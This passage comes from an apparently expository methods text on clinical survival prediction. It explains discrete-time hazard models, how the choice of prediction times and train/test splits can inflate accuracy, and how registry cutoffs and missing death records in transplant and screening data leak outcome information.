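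The constant hazard of 0.02 per month from the opening example gives a risk of 1.98 per cent in each month. Monthly survival is therefore 0.9802, and raising that to the twelfth power gives 79 per cent survival after a year, as before.

With 30-day intervals, the patient who had creatinine tests on days 0, 90 and 120 and died on day 185 becomes seven rows. The second column shows the creatinine values (in mg/dL) the model should receive, and the third shows the values it would receive if the analyst used the latest value at the end of each interval.

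| Days | Creatinine at start | Creatinine at end | Death in interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 0.9 | 0.9 | no |
| 30–60 | 0.9 | 0.9 | no |
| 60–90 | 0.9 | 1.5 | no |
| 90–120 | 1.5 | 1.2 | no |
| 120–150 | 1.2 | 1.2 | no |
| 150–180 | 1.2 | 1.2 | no |
| 180–210 | 1.2 | none, already dead | yes |

Fitting the model means finding the hazards that make the observed rows most probable. This patient survived six intervals and died in the seventh, so the probability of his record is (1 − h₁) · … · (1 − h₆) · h₇. A patient whose observation ends after four intervals contributes (1 − h₁) · … · (1 − h₄). If dᵢⱼ is 1 when patient i has the event in interval j and 0 otherwise, the likelihood over all rows is

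L = ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ hᵢⱼ^dᵢⱼ · (1 − hᵢⱼ)^(1 − dᵢⱼ)

This is also the formula for a set of independent yes/no outcomes. Although a patient's rows all describe one person, their probabilities can be multiplied because each hazard is conditional on survival up to that interval, as *Mechanisms and mediation in survival analysis* explains. An analyst can therefore fit the model with logistic regression or any other classifier that returns probabilities. According to *Reduction techniques for survival analysis*, this is why the approach is popular in deep learning.

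Logistic regression gives odds ratios. If the analyst instead models log(−log(1 − h)) as αⱼ + βz, where z is the covariate and αⱼ sets the general level of risk in interval j, then β is a log hazard ratio. *Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies* (2026) notes that the estimate of β closely matches the Cox estimate when the intervals are short.

*Discrete-Time Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Mortality Prediction* turned 299 patients into 1,215 rows that kept all 96 deaths, and used the first five intervals to calculate the risk of death within 180 days. It used length of follow-up only to determine how many rows each patient has, whereas many studies of heart failure patients from Faisalabad used it as a predictor.

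End-of-interval values inflate accuracy more when the intervals are long. In the waiting-list example, a crisis marker appears in 80 per cent of patients during their last 30 days of life and in 5 per cent at other times. With 90-day rows, the marker's value at the start of each row predicts death in that interval with an AUC of 0.625, while the last value recorded in the interval gives about 0.87. With 30-day rows the two AUCs are practically equal, because patients who die during a row are already in their last 30 days of life when it starts.

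### From one interval to a long horizon

A model with 30-day rows forecasts 30 days ahead. A one-year forecast needs about twelve hazards, and all but the first depend on later creatinine values, which is the same problem as with the Cox model. Taking those values from the finished file leaks up to eleven months of later measurements. Keeping today's values for the whole year avoids that leak, but doing so gave a patient with the crisis marker an estimated risk of 77 per cent instead of 20.

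One solution is to label each row with the outcome over the full horizon, as landmarking does. With a one-year horizon, all seven rows of the patient above get the label "died within a year".

If a patient is censored 100 days after a row begins, that row has no one-year label. Dropping such rows overstates the risk, because the rows of patients who die within the same 100 days are kept. Stacked landmark data avoid this by treating the time from each row's start as a survival time that may be censored. The other solution is to keep the short intervals and forecast the covariates too, as a joint model does.

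*Comparing machine learning approaches to incorporate time-varying covariates* (Cygu, Seow and colleagues, 2023) used 365-day rows for adults diagnosed with cancer in Ontario between 2008 and 2015. It compared these with yearly cohorts, in which everyone who reaches an anniversary of diagnosis enters a new cohort with their current covariates. Models trained on interval rows generally had a higher C-index and time-dependent AUC, and gradient boosting did best in both designs.

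But the two designs forecast different distances ahead. For a patient who died two and a half years after diagnosis, the cohort for year 0 used her covariates at diagnosis, while her last interval row used those from year 2. If the scoring compared patients by their current rows, as is usual with this layout, part of the gain came from the shorter horizon. That part would help a doctor who updates the forecast every year, but not one making a forecast on the day of diagnosis.

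### Which moments become rows

Sampling on a fixed grid, such as the first day of each month on a waiting list, gives the most rows to the patients who stay longest, and the late rows come from a small and unusual group. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* stopped its daily predictions at day 30 because only 872 catheter episodes, 2.8 per cent, were still at risk after that. For estimating a hazard, these unequal row counts are correct, because each month at risk counts once.

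Sherman and colleagues worried that patients with long hospital stays would dominate the training data, so they drew six rows at random, with replacement, from each admission. The AUC for death in hospital rose from 0.882 to 0.900. Their AUC counted each patient once, which may be why giving patients equal weight in training worked well.

Equal sampling has a cost that an AUC cannot reveal. Suppose that patients on a list die at 2 per cent a month and that the registry follows all of them until death. They have 50 monthly rows on average, one of which ends in death. Now draw one random row per patient. Someone who died in the first month always supplies a death, while someone who died in month 100 does so once in a hundred draws. The expected share of deaths among the drawn rows is

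−0.02 · ln(0.02) / 0.98 ≈ 0.08

A model trained on these rows would predict an average monthly risk of 8 per cent, four times too high. Choosing a random time within each record causes this error because the length of the record depends on the outcome. The analyst can avoid it by drawing a month for every patient from the same range, say 1 to 24, and keeping only patients still at risk in that month.

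Using one row per visit over-represents sick patients and their sickest periods, because that is when they see doctors. This is appropriate if the model will run at visits. When Sherman and colleagues predicted low potassium each time a doctor ordered the test, the AUC was 0.738, compared with 0.829 for predictions every 12 hours. They suggest that the task is harder because doctors often order the test when they already suspect a change. A hospital that ran the model trained on test orders every 12 hours would be using it on different patients from those it was trained on.

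Sliding-window sampling moves an input window and an outcome window along the record in small steps. Long stays contribute more rows than short ones, and many rows contain no event. If the steps are shorter than the outcome window, the same event appears in several rows.

In *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021) compared four ways of choosing the prediction time, using the same 19,976 admissions to a Danish hospital. Their models predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 12 hours of data. For each method, they trained five algorithms and tested them on held-out data with prediction times chosen the same way.

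| Prediction time | Rows with sepsis to rows without | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours before onset; a random time for patients without sepsis | 1:15 | 0.906 |
| every six hours | 1:750 | 0.756 |
| every six hours, once the patient shows signs of organ dysfunction | 1:483 | 0.747 |
| whenever staff assess the patient's vital signs | 1:244 | 0.779 |

The algorithm that scored 0.906 reached only 0.566 when it made predictions every six hours. The best-scoring version is the only one that no hospital could use, because nobody knows when sepsis is 12 hours away. That version associated higher blood oxygen with a higher risk of sepsis. Lauritsen and colleagues call this association wrong and suspect that the sampling produced it.

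### Counting back from the event

When an analyst uses data from just before the event for patients who had it, and from an arbitrary time for everyone else, the model learns to recognise how close the event is. Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) call this temporal bias in *Temporal bias in case-control design*. A case-control study, which compares people who had an event with people who did not, is open to this error when the event date determines when the cases are observed.

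Yuan and colleagues illustrate it with Lyme disease. The researchers who first described the disease in the 1970s studied patients who already had arthritis. They recognised the earlier rash as a warning sign, but not the tick bite that came before it. A doctor relying on their findings would have missed patients who had been bitten but had no rash yet.

Yuan and colleagues' first detailed example is lipoprotein(a), a blood protein linked to heart attacks. INTERHEART, a large international study, measured it in patients who had come to hospital with a heart attack and in matched controls. Yuan and colleagues took the published values for 4,441 Chinese patients and their controls and simulated how each patient's level might have risen from a healthy starting value. They then took each patient's simulated level at a random point along the way.

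When the level rose smoothly, the association was 17 to 64 per cent as strong as reported. It came within about 2 per cent of the reported strength only if the level jumped in the first hundredth of the period and then stayed high. A steady rise is on average half complete at a random moment, so assuming one leads almost directly to a large reduction.

The weak point is the assumption that lipoprotein(a) levels rise before a heart attack. Levels are partly inherited, and if a patient's level had been high all his life, the original estimate would be about right. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the data to settle this do not exist. As indirect evidence, they examined 7,128 patients with repeated tests at Boston hospitals, 2,587 of whom had had a heart attack. Individual readings varied by a standard deviation of 12.2 mg/dL, against a mean of 49.4. Using each heart attack patient's lowest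 reading reduced the association to 52 per cent of its strength with a randomly timed reading, and using the highest increased it to 137 per cent. This shows that the timing of the test matters, but not that levels rise before a heart attack.

The second example predicts childbirth from 2015 insurance claims, using 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December and 30,000 women of the same ages and postal areas who did not. Yuan and colleagues chose this outcome because its course is well known. One set of models used a month of records from three months before the birth, or before a matched date for women who did not give birth. Another set used every woman's records from January.

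Models trained and tested on the months before birth performed best. When Yuan and colleagues tested the same models on January records, which a real forecast would use, performance dropped sharply. Models trained and tested on January records came in between. Many women who gave birth late in the year were not yet pregnant in January, and the models trained on the months before birth confidently predicted that they would not give birth. A recurrent neural network, the more powerful method, did better than logistic regression on the months before birth but worse on January records.

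In the third example, Yuan and colleagues tried to explain a failed replication. In a Spanish study, heart attack patients and controls reported their olive oil consumption over the past year, and the heaviest consumers had fewer heart attacks. An Italian study that covered the past two years did not find this. Yuan and colleagues simulated both designs with data from the Nurses' Health Study, an American cohort, using 3,188 people with heart attacks and 94,893 without. The simulated studies found the protective effect when they covered one year, but only 41 per cent of the 200 that covered two years had a statistically significant result. The difference in design could therefore explain the disagreement, though the Spanish and Italian patients may also have differed in other ways.

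Direct comparisons of study designs have also generally found higher measured accuracy with case–control sampling than with cohorts. *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations* used the same source population, predictors and type of neural network for both designs. The case–control models had AUCs above 0.80, compared with around 0.70 for the cohort models. *Cohort Versus Nested Case-Control Design for Prediction Models of Rare Outcomes* (Fan, Azadnajafabad and colleagues, 2026) predicted stomach and bowel cancers in younger people, and its case–control designs generally discriminated better in internal tests. Within two years, 0.12 to 0.17 per cent of the people in its cohorts developed cancer, but the matched samples had ten controls for every case, which fixed the share of cases at about 9 per cent.

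Keeping all the cases and only some of the controls does not in itself cause a leak. Suppose an analyst builds monthly rows correctly and then discards nine out of ten rows without a death to save computing time. A risk of 2 per cent becomes 17 per cent in the reduced data, but the ranking of patients is unaffected, and weighting each remaining row without a death by ten restores the true risk. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* argues for weighting performance metrics in such samples as well. Weighting does not fix the leak in rows whose prediction time was set using the date of the event.

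Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from a date that anyone can identify at the time, such as a birthday or the first of a month. Alternatives are to draw several windows from each patient's history, or to look back a random length of time, which can extend to before the illness began. Covariates that never change, such as genes, are not affected by this bias.

### A gap between the inputs and the outcome

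Many studies leave a gap, which Lauritsen and colleagues call the lead window, between the last input and the start of the outcome window. For a prediction on day 100 with a 30-day gap and a 90-day outcome window, the model receives data up to day 100 and predicts deaths from day 131 to day 220. The gap gives doctors time to act. It also prevents the model from scoring well just by detecting patients who are already dying. The crisis marker would do no better than guessing here, because more than 30 days before death it is no more common in patients who die than in those who survive.

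A patient who dies on day 110 falls into the gap. If the analyst removes her, the model estimates risk only among people who survive the gap, and the doctor cannot identify them on day 100. If the analyst keeps her as a patient without an event, the model estimates the chance of dying in the window after the gap, so someone about to die before that window could receive a low estimate. Both quantities are valid, but a study needs to specify which one it reports.

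A gap does not help if the analyst measures it backwards from the event, because the prediction time still depends on the outcome. This was true of the childbirth models, which had a gap of three months, the sepsis models, which had one of 12 hours, and Sherman and colleagues' model with the AUC of 0.963, which had one of 24 hours. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a review of models for children's intensive care, treats it as a mark of quality when a study states, justifies and enforces both its starting time and its gap.

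### Daily predictions with competing events

A competing event prevents the one the model predicts, as when a heart transplant rules out death on the waiting list. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of modeling approaches for static and dynamic prediction*, studied how to handle such events when a model makes a prediction every day. Their data came from 27,478 admissions to the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, with 30,862 periods when a patient had a catheter in a large vein. A bloodstream infection ended 970 of these periods, death or palliative care 1,466, and discharge or removal of the catheter 28,426.

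One study used a row for every 24 hours, up to day 30, to predict infection within the next seven days. Its random forests used 21 predictors and treated the outcome in four ways: infection or not; infection, death, discharge or none of these; time to infection, with other events treated as censoring; and time to each kind of event. Three of the approaches performed about equally well. The AUC was 0.74 when the catheter went in and 0.77 on day 5, and it declined afterwards.

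The models that censored patients at discharge or death predicted too many infections. At the start of the catheter period, the daily version predicted 1.58 times as many as occurred. The usual assumption about censored patients fails here, because a patient who has gone home can no longer get an infection in hospital. Suppose 1,000 patients have catheters. In the first interval 10 get an infection and 500 go home, and in the second 5 of the remaining 490 get one. The true risk is 15 in 1,000, or 1.5 per cent. Treating the 500 as censored gives

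1 − (1 − 10/1,000) · (1 − 5/490) = 2.0 per cent

The correct calculation multiplies each interval's infection risk by the share of patients who have had no event of any kind before that interval: 0.010 + 0.490 × 5/490 = 0.015. Albu and colleagues also found a simple fix. Keeping patients in the risk set until day 7, even if they had died or left, brought the ratio of predicted to actual infections close to 1.

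The simple yes/no model worked as well as the more complex ones because the hospital knew how every catheter period ended. In a transplant registry, observation of some patients ends before the outcome, so the result does not directly apply there. Albu and colleagues also rounded event times up to whole days to save computing time. Rounding an infection on day 6.1 down to day 6 would have given the model information about the infection before it happened.

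### All of a patient's rows on one side of the split

Researchers who choose test data at random usually choose it row by row, because most software does so by default. With interval data, this puts the same patients into both training and test sets. The man who died on day 185 has seven rows, all labelled "died within a year". If a random quarter of rows goes into the test set and one of his is among them, the chance that his other six are too is 0.25⁶, or about 1 in 4,000. His age, blood group and date of listing are the same in every row, so a flexible model can use them to match his test rows to his training rows and predict the same label.

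The effect is less predictable when each label covers a single interval. A training row that begins on day 180 shows that the patient survived all the earlier intervals. But if that row records his death, a model that recognises him may assign too high a risk to his earlier rows.

The analyst should therefore put all of a patient's rows on the same side of the train-test split, and do the same inside cross-validation. Sherman et al. and Albu et al. kept all the rows of an admission together, but a patient with two admissions could still appear on both sides, so splitting by patient is safer.

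Albu and colleagues also describe a small leak of this kind in their own work. A random forest trains each tree on part of the data and checks it on the rest. Their software required every tree to receive the same number of rows, so they removed some training rows at random, and these rows were then used for checking. They call this "in essence a test leak". They found a negligible effect when they compared their results with those from other software, but they warn that it could be larger with more predictors, which would make patients easier to recognise.

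### Scoring patients who have many rows

A study can treat every interval row as a separate observation. The AUC is then the chance that a row followed by the event has a higher score than a row not followed by it. *Development of an enhanced scoring system to predict ICU readmission* describes this as common practice for hospital warning scores and notes that this approach treats repeated measurements of one patient as independent.

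Another option is to choose one prediction per patient, but this can leak the outcome if the choice depends on it. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a widely used sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 of them with sepsis. They first took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for the others, which gave an AUC of 0.86. When they instead checked at every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62, and the share of alerts that were correct fell from 14.5 to about 4 per cent.

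Choosing the scores from the eight hours before onset requires knowing when sepsis began, and it discards earlier false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis. The size of the effect varies. Tuttle and colleagues cite a study of the same model in four hospital systems, where the AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 when calculated per stay and 0.75 to 0.85 when calculated per prediction.

Lu and He simulated patients to find out whether updated covariates improve predictions and whether machine learning uses them better than a Cox model. They compared four models. A Cox model and a single survival tree used interval rows, while another Cox model and a random survival forest used only baseline values. They ran four scenarios 100 times each, three with 1,000 patients and one with 300. Among other measures, they calculated an AUC for events by time 12, using covariates up to time 6:

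| What determines the hazard | Cox, interval rows | Cox, baseline | Forest, baseline | Tree, interval rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baseline covariates and an updated one | 0.761 | 0.714 | 0.700 | 0.721 |
| baseline covariates only | 0.741 | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.717 |
| abrupt steps in two updated covariates | 0.485 | 0.498 | 0.650 | 0.640 |
| a formula that fits none of the models (300 patients) | 0.639 | 0.633 | 0.627 | 0.609 |

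When an updated covariate had an effect and the Cox model was the right one, interval rows raised the AUC by about 0.05 and the C-index from 0.681 to 0.696. When the hazard changed in steps, neither Cox model did better than guessing. The tree did, but its results varied so much that Lu and He recommend at least 2,000 patients for it. When the updated covariates had no effect, in 40 of 100 runs the AUC for events by time 6 still favoured the Cox model that included them. The C-index did so in only 5 runs, so a small gain in AUC is weak evidence that updated covariates are useful.

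Lu and He do not say which of a patient's rows supplied the risk score for the C-index. They do give a prediction time for the AUC, time 6, but their formula compares everyone who had the event by time 12 with everyone who did not, whether or not they were still at risk at time 6. If Lu and He applied the formula as written, the AUC would include patients who died at time 4, whose last covariates date from just before death. Counting only patients still at risk at time 6 would make the AUC a proper measure of a six-unit forecast.

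## How can a registry's end date reveal the outcome?

Later information can leak into a model even if every input dates from before the prediction time and the analyst chose the rows without looking at the outcome. If a patient entered the registry shortly before the extraction date, there has been little time to observe whether he survives. A model that can estimate his entry date from his data can also estimate how long he could have been followed. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs*, by Yanqi Xu and colleagues, examines this administrative-cutoff leakage.

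### Recent patients who count only if they die

Let D be the date of a patient's record, which is also the prediction time, and τ the date the data were extracted. The longest possible follow-up is τ − D. In data extracted on 1 January 2026, a record from January 2019 can have up to seven years of follow-up, while one from January 2024 can have only two.

A model can infer a record's age even when the date is not an input. Xu and colleagues list devices, clinical protocols, laboratory methods and documentation habits among the things that change over the years and reveal a record's age. On the US heart waiting list, a first status of 1A means that the candidate joined under the old allocation system. A column that hospitals began to complete only in a certain year also helps to date a record.

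A small example shows how the date becomes predictive. Suppose 1,000 patients entered a registry more than five years before the extraction date and another 1,000 entered two years before it. All have the same constant hazard of 0.07 per year, and nobody drops out. Among the older records, 295 patients die within five years and 705 survive. Among the recent ones, 131 die within the two available years and 869 are alive at the extraction date. Nobody knows whether those 869 will survive for five years, so a simple five-year AUC leaves them out, and the only recent patients who count are those who died. A model that merely gives recent patients the higher risk ranks 131 of the 426 deaths above every survivor and ties on the other 295:

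AUC = 131/426 + 1/2 × 295/426 = 0.65

The C-index for the same model is 0.5. It can compare a patient who entered the registry early with one who entered recently only during the first two years of follow-up, while both are under observation, and in that time either is equally likely to die first.

Xu and colleagues call this symmetric censoring, because the extraction date cuts off deaths and survival in the same way. In many registries the cut is asymmetric. A hospital can report a death or a cancer whenever it happens, but a patient counts as event-free only up to the last visit or chart entry. Suppose each recent survivor in the example had a last visit one year after entry, while deaths in the second year were still recorded. The recent patient would then die first in 64 per cent of the pairs of one older and one recent patient that the C-index can compare, although the hazards are still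 identical, because the survivors leave the comparison after a year while the patients who are about to die stay in it.

Selecting patients by how their wait ended has a similar effect. The waiting-list cohort included nobody who was still waiting, so recent candidates could appear in it only if their wait had ended quickly.

### A simulation with no real signal

Xu and colleagues simulated 10,000 records dated from 2018 to 2025, with a cutoff in 2026. Each record had 128 features. Of these, 32 depended on the date to a degree the researchers could set, and the other 96 were noise. The hazard was 0.07 per year for everyone, and patients dropped out at random. No feature was related to risk, so every model should have scored about 0.5 on a fair test. For 57 per cent of the records, the cutoff came less than five years after the record date.

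They added a third scenario as a contrast, in which risk really did rise over the years and the latest records had about 4.5 times the hazard of the earliest. These are the results for a five-year horizon:

| Scenario | AUC, date alone | AUC, discrete-time model | AUC, Cox model | C-index, discrete-time model | C-index, Cox model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| symmetric censoring | 0.745 | 0.733 | 0.453 | 0.506 | 0.505 |
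| asymmetric censoring | 0.824 | 0.806 | 0.820 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| real rise in risk | 0.831 | 0.814 | 0.822 | 0.587 | 0.597 |

In the symmetric case, the Cox model stayed near chance because it compares patients only within the risk set, so recent patients' shorter follow-up does not make them look riskier. A classifier trained directly on five-year outcomes reached an AUC of 0.740 because all the recent patients with known outcomes had experienced the event.

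The discrete-time model's 0.733 is more surprising, since its likelihood allows for censoring. The extraction date can leak in through an unfinished last interval. Suppose the intervals are years and a patient entered two and a half years before the extraction date. If she dies in month 27, the file has a third-year row for her that ends in death. If she survives, her third year is incomplete, and an analyst who keeps only finished intervals has no row for it. Every third-year row for patients who entered when she did then ends in death. The analyst can prevent this by also dropping the unfinished interval for patients who died.

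Asymmetric censoring and a real rise in risk produce almost the same scores, so we cannot tell from a high score which of them produced it. The scenario with the real rise also had the cutoff. When Xu and colleagues extended follow-up to remove the cutoff's effect, the discrete-time model's AUC fell from 0.814 to 0.581, so most of its apparent accuracy had come from the cutoff. A real trend belongs in a forecast because it changes the probability that a doctor should quote, but it helps little in ranking the patients she sees in one week, whose records all have nearly the same date.

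### Four checks on a set of mammograms

Xu and colleagues then tested 25,511 screening mammograms from 8,702 women, taken between January 2013 and August 2020. They found cancers in pathology records and used later screening visits to confirm that women were free of cancer. In the first version of the data, follow-up also stopped in August 2020, so its median length was 4.5 years for the earlier exams and 1.3 years for the later ones. The second version extended follow-up of the same exams to August 2025. They trained the same type of image network on each version and kept each woman's exams together when splitting the data.

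The first check is whether the inputs reveal the date. The analyst trains a model to predict the date from the inputs, without using outcome data, and compares it with one trained on shuffled dates. A network predicted the year of a mammogram with an AUC of 0.83.

The next check is the share of records dated less than one prediction horizon before the extraction date. The analyst then uses the date alone as a risk score, with later dates counting as higher risk, and computes the usual measures of accuracy. If this date-only benchmark scores clearly above 0.5, a model could reach the same score without learning anything about the patients.

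| Horizon | Exams too recent, first version | AUC, date alone, first version | AUC, image model, first version | AUC, date alone, extended follow-up | AUC, image model, extended follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 39% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 3 years | 56% | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 4 years | 73% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 5 years | 86% | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

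One could have "predicted" five-year cancer with an AUC of 0.96 without looking at the images. The image model's AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 as the horizon lengthened, which is suspicious because later events are usually harder to predict. With extended follow-up, the AUC was 0.68 at every horizon. The C-index fell much less, from 0.70 to 0.67, and would hardly have revealed the problem. Because the researchers trained a new model on the extended data, the drop in AUC from 0.86 to 0.68 combines the effects of better training labels and a fairer test.

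The last check, outcome-conditional date concordance (OCDC), uses the finished model's predictions. It takes all pairs of records with the same event status and nearly the same length of follow-up, and measures how often the later record received the higher predicted risk, counting ties as half. For example, a pair might be two women, one examined in 2014 and the other in 2017, who were both free of cancer when last seen two years after their exams. If the model is not using the date, it should rate the 2017 exam as riskier in about half of such pairs. The image model's OCDC was 0.56 to 0.58 in the first version and 0.49 after the extension.

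OCDC also rises when risk really changes over time. In the simulation, the discrete-time model's OCDC was 0.67 under symmetric censoring and 0.74 when risk actually rose. A high OCDC is therefore a reason to check the follow-up and the trend in event rates, not proof of leakage.

### The n-year rule and its price

Xu and colleagues recommend that a forecast over n years should use only data with at least n years of possible follow-up after the latest record:

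τ − max D ≥ n

An analyst can meet this condition by waiting for more follow-up, by removing the recent records or by shortening the horizon. The simulation compared the first two with inverse-probability weighting, the usual correction for censoring. The figures are for the discrete-time model:

| Remedy | AUC, symmetric | AUC, asymmetric | C-index, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.733 | 0.806 | 0.606 |
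| weighting | 0.704 | 0.779 | 0.621 |
| longer follow-up | 0.497 | 0.513 | 0.505 |
| recent records removed | 0.500 | 0.630 | 0.539 |

Weighting barely helps because it can only give more weight to patients whose outcome is in the file, and the file cannot contain a recent patient who has survived for five years. In the example with 2,000 patients, weighting would lower the AUC only from 0.65 to 0.61.

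Removing recent records solves the symmetric case but only part of the asymmetric one. Each remaining patient could have had five years of follow-up, but the later patients still have fewer visits that could confirm they survived those years, so the analyst also has to establish survival in the same way for everyone.

The rule discards many records when the forecast horizon is long. It would remove 57 per cent of the simulated records and 86 per cent of the first version of the mammogram dataset, leaving about 3,600 mammograms. The lost records are the newest, which reflect current equipment and treatment. With a heart file frozen at the end of 2025, a five-year forecast could use no candidate listed after 2020, which leaves little more than two years of patients from the present allocation system. A six-week forecast, like that of the US candidate risk score, would lose only the last six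 weeks. If censoring is symmetric, the analyst can probably apply the rule only to the test data and keep recent patients in the training data of a Cox model, since the Cox model in the simulation did not learn the date from them.

### Reports of death and proof of life

Whether censoring is symmetric depends on how a registry learns that patients have died or are still alive. *Externally Verified Deaths with New Process Change and Description of All Deaths* (Noreen-Burns and Verbeke, 2022) describes the American rules. A transplant hospital must report a death within 14 days of learning of it, but it confirms that a patient is alive only on the next scheduled form. In a file frozen ten months after a group of transplants, a death in month 9 may already appear, while the last proof that a survivor is alive dates from month 6.

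This distorted early research on the heart allocation system introduced in October 2018. Several studies reported that fewer patients survived a transplant under the new rules. In *An updated estimate of posttransplant survival*, Lazenby, Narang and colleagues suspected that those studies had ended follow-up too early. They used SRTR data on 2,594 patients who received a heart in the year from November 2016 and 2,761 in the year from November 2018. With follow-up until March 2021, one-year survival was 90.6 per cent before the change (confidence interval 89.5 to 91.8) and 90.8 per cent after it (89.7 to 91.9). When they ignored data after October 2019, the estimate for the later group fell to 82.2 per cent.

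The early cutoff almost doubled the apparent risk of death in the first year for patients under the new system. A model trained on such a file could associate the new status codes with a higher risk of death. According to the study's conference abstract (2022), any similar cohort from the US transplant registry could have this bias.

In the survival analyses of HIV cohorts in *Mortality in Patients with HIV-1 Infection Starting Antiretroviral Therapy*, the researchers closed the analysis of each cohort six months before its database closed, which gave them time to learn which patients were still in care. They counted anyone with no recorded death or visit in those six months as lost from the last visit onwards.

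### Patients without a death record

Suppose 100 transplant recipients all have their last clinic visit one year after the operation. Ten die in the second year, and the registry records all ten deaths from a national list. If the analyst counts these deaths but ends the survivors' follow-up at their last visit, only the ten who die remain at risk in the second year, and the Kaplan–Meier curve falls to zero.

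The analyst can handle this consistently in two ways. She can assume that everyone without a death record is alive, which gives the correct 90 per cent if the list of deaths is complete, but 95 per cent if it misses half of them. Or she can end everyone's follow-up at the last visit and ignore later deaths, but then she has no estimate for the second year.

SRTR uses both, according to its *Technical Methods for the Program-Specific Reports* (2026). For patient survival, it assumes people are alive unless a source reports their death. For the transplanted kidney's survival, it stops at the last follow-up form and ignores later deaths, because the kidney may have failed at some unknown time before the patient died. For one-year survival, it follows the most recent recipients for only 182 days, whether they lived or died, because their one-year data are not yet available.

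When SRTR added the federal Death Master File to its reports on transplant centres in July 2002, many survival rates improved, even though the file added deaths. SRTR's *How accurate are Transplant Center-Reported Survival Data?* explains that the file also added survival time for patients the centres had lost track of.

Combining registries puts both conventions in one dataset. *Differences in excess mortality by recipient sex after liver transplant* used SRTR data alongside data from the Collaborative Transplant Study (CTS), to which participating centres report deaths once a year. Patients without a death record remain under observation in the SRTR data, but CTS patients leave observation when their centre loses touch with them, so their later deaths do not appear. A model trained on the pooled data could predict risk from any variable that indicates which registry a patient came from.

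The German transplant registry has this problem within one file. *Initial data analysis of the national German transplantation registry* (Klein, Grieser and colleagues, 2026) covers 14,954 adults who received a first kidney from a deceased donor between 2006 and 2016. The law requires centres to report three years of follow-up to a quality institute, so the last dates in the follow-up table cluster at one, two and three years. Of the 3,185 deaths in the file, 2,116 come only from Eurotransplant, the organisation that allocates organs, and some of them happened after year 3. An analyst who combined deaths from both sources with last contacts from the follow-up table would therefore have a sample in which the dead are heavily over-represented after year 3. Using only Eurotransplant's dates leaves 10,937 patients for analysis, while combining the quality institute's deaths and graft failures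 with the follow-up table leaves 14,471.

### Deaths that never reach the file

The completeness of American death records has changed over time. The transplant network began to add outside death records in 2004. In 2011 the government restricted access to the Death Master File, and from 2013 the network's staff had to confirm each outside record by hand from a second source, such as an obituary. According to Noreen-Burns and Verbeke, the staff gave priority to deaths that affected the published one-year and three-year survival rates. In early 2022 the network automated the search, and about 35,000 deaths entered the database. Of the added deaths among transplant recipients, 90 per cent had happened between 5 and 25 years after the operation. A research file from January 2022 could therefore list a patient as alive when the July file showed that the patient had died years earlier.

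The research file omits deaths that staff cannot confirm, and these are not a random sample. Among recipients who died between 2005 and 2021, Hispanic patients made up 10 per cent of the deaths that hospitals reported and 21 per cent of the unconfirmed ones. A model trained on the file could therefore overestimate how long Hispanic patients live.

*Discrepant Outcomes between National Kidney Transplant Data Registries in the United States*, by Yu, King and colleagues, compared the three national datasets on American kidney transplants, using their records for 2000 to 2019 as they stood in 2020. UNOS is the organisation that ran the transplant network's database, and USRDS is the US Renal Data System.

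| Dataset | Recipients | Recorded deaths | Annual death rate by 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNOS | 315,346 | 77,605 | 2.31% |
| SRTR | 315,152 | 87,149 | 4.00% |
| USRDS | 311,955 | 89,515 | 4.03% |

The UNOS file had been missing more deaths as the years went on, so a model trained on it could have learned that recent recipients were safer. The deaths added in 2022 should have filled in some of the missing ones.

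Some gaps in registry data have little effect on survival estimates. Since September 2020, SRTR has had only limited access to federal dialysis records, which it had used to check when transplanted kidneys failed. *SRC – AMS Meeting Minutes* (2025), from one of SRTR's committees, compares estimates for 215,116 earlier transplants with and without those records. Without them, estimated one-year survival stayed at 93.7 per cent and seven-year survival rose from 69.6 to 70.4 per cent. However, the records changed 8.6 per cent of the failure dates, by a median of 109 days, which is enough to move a failure into or out of a 90-day outcome window.

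A larger gap concerns patients whom hospitals remove from the waiting list because they have become too sick. In *Implications for Changes in US Federal Death Record Databases*, Masotti, Johnson and colleagues calculated the share who were alive a year later. Between 2015 and 2023, it rose from 38 to 62 per cent for heart candidates, from 23 to 54 per cent for liver candidates and from 32 to 45 per cent for lung candidates. They call the increase implausible and suspect that the federal death records have become less accurate. Adjusting for the patients' characteristics did not remove the increase, and according to the committee's minutes, later transplants of several organs did not cause it.

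The exact mechanism is uncertain, because the steepest rise came years after the 2011 restriction. Stricter checking cannot be the whole explanation, because the figures come from SRTR's internal database, which includes unconfirmed deaths. The committee found no such fall in the death rate among kidney candidates. Many of them are on dialysis, so the federal Medicare agency may learn of their deaths independently.

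Missing deaths make recent patients look safer, whereas late proof of survival makes them look sicker. Missing deaths would push the score in the date-only benchmark below 0.5, so an analyst should treat a clear departure from 0.5 in either direction as a warning. The n-year rule does not help, because waiting longer will not reveal a death that no source has recorded. Only a more complete source can show how many deaths are missing. In January 2025 the SRTR committee voted to buy records from the National Death Index, the federal compilation of state death certificates, and to check everyone removed from the waiting lists against it. The committee had estimated that a sample of about 4,000 people would cost less than $4,000.

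## How much has leakage inflated published hospital models?

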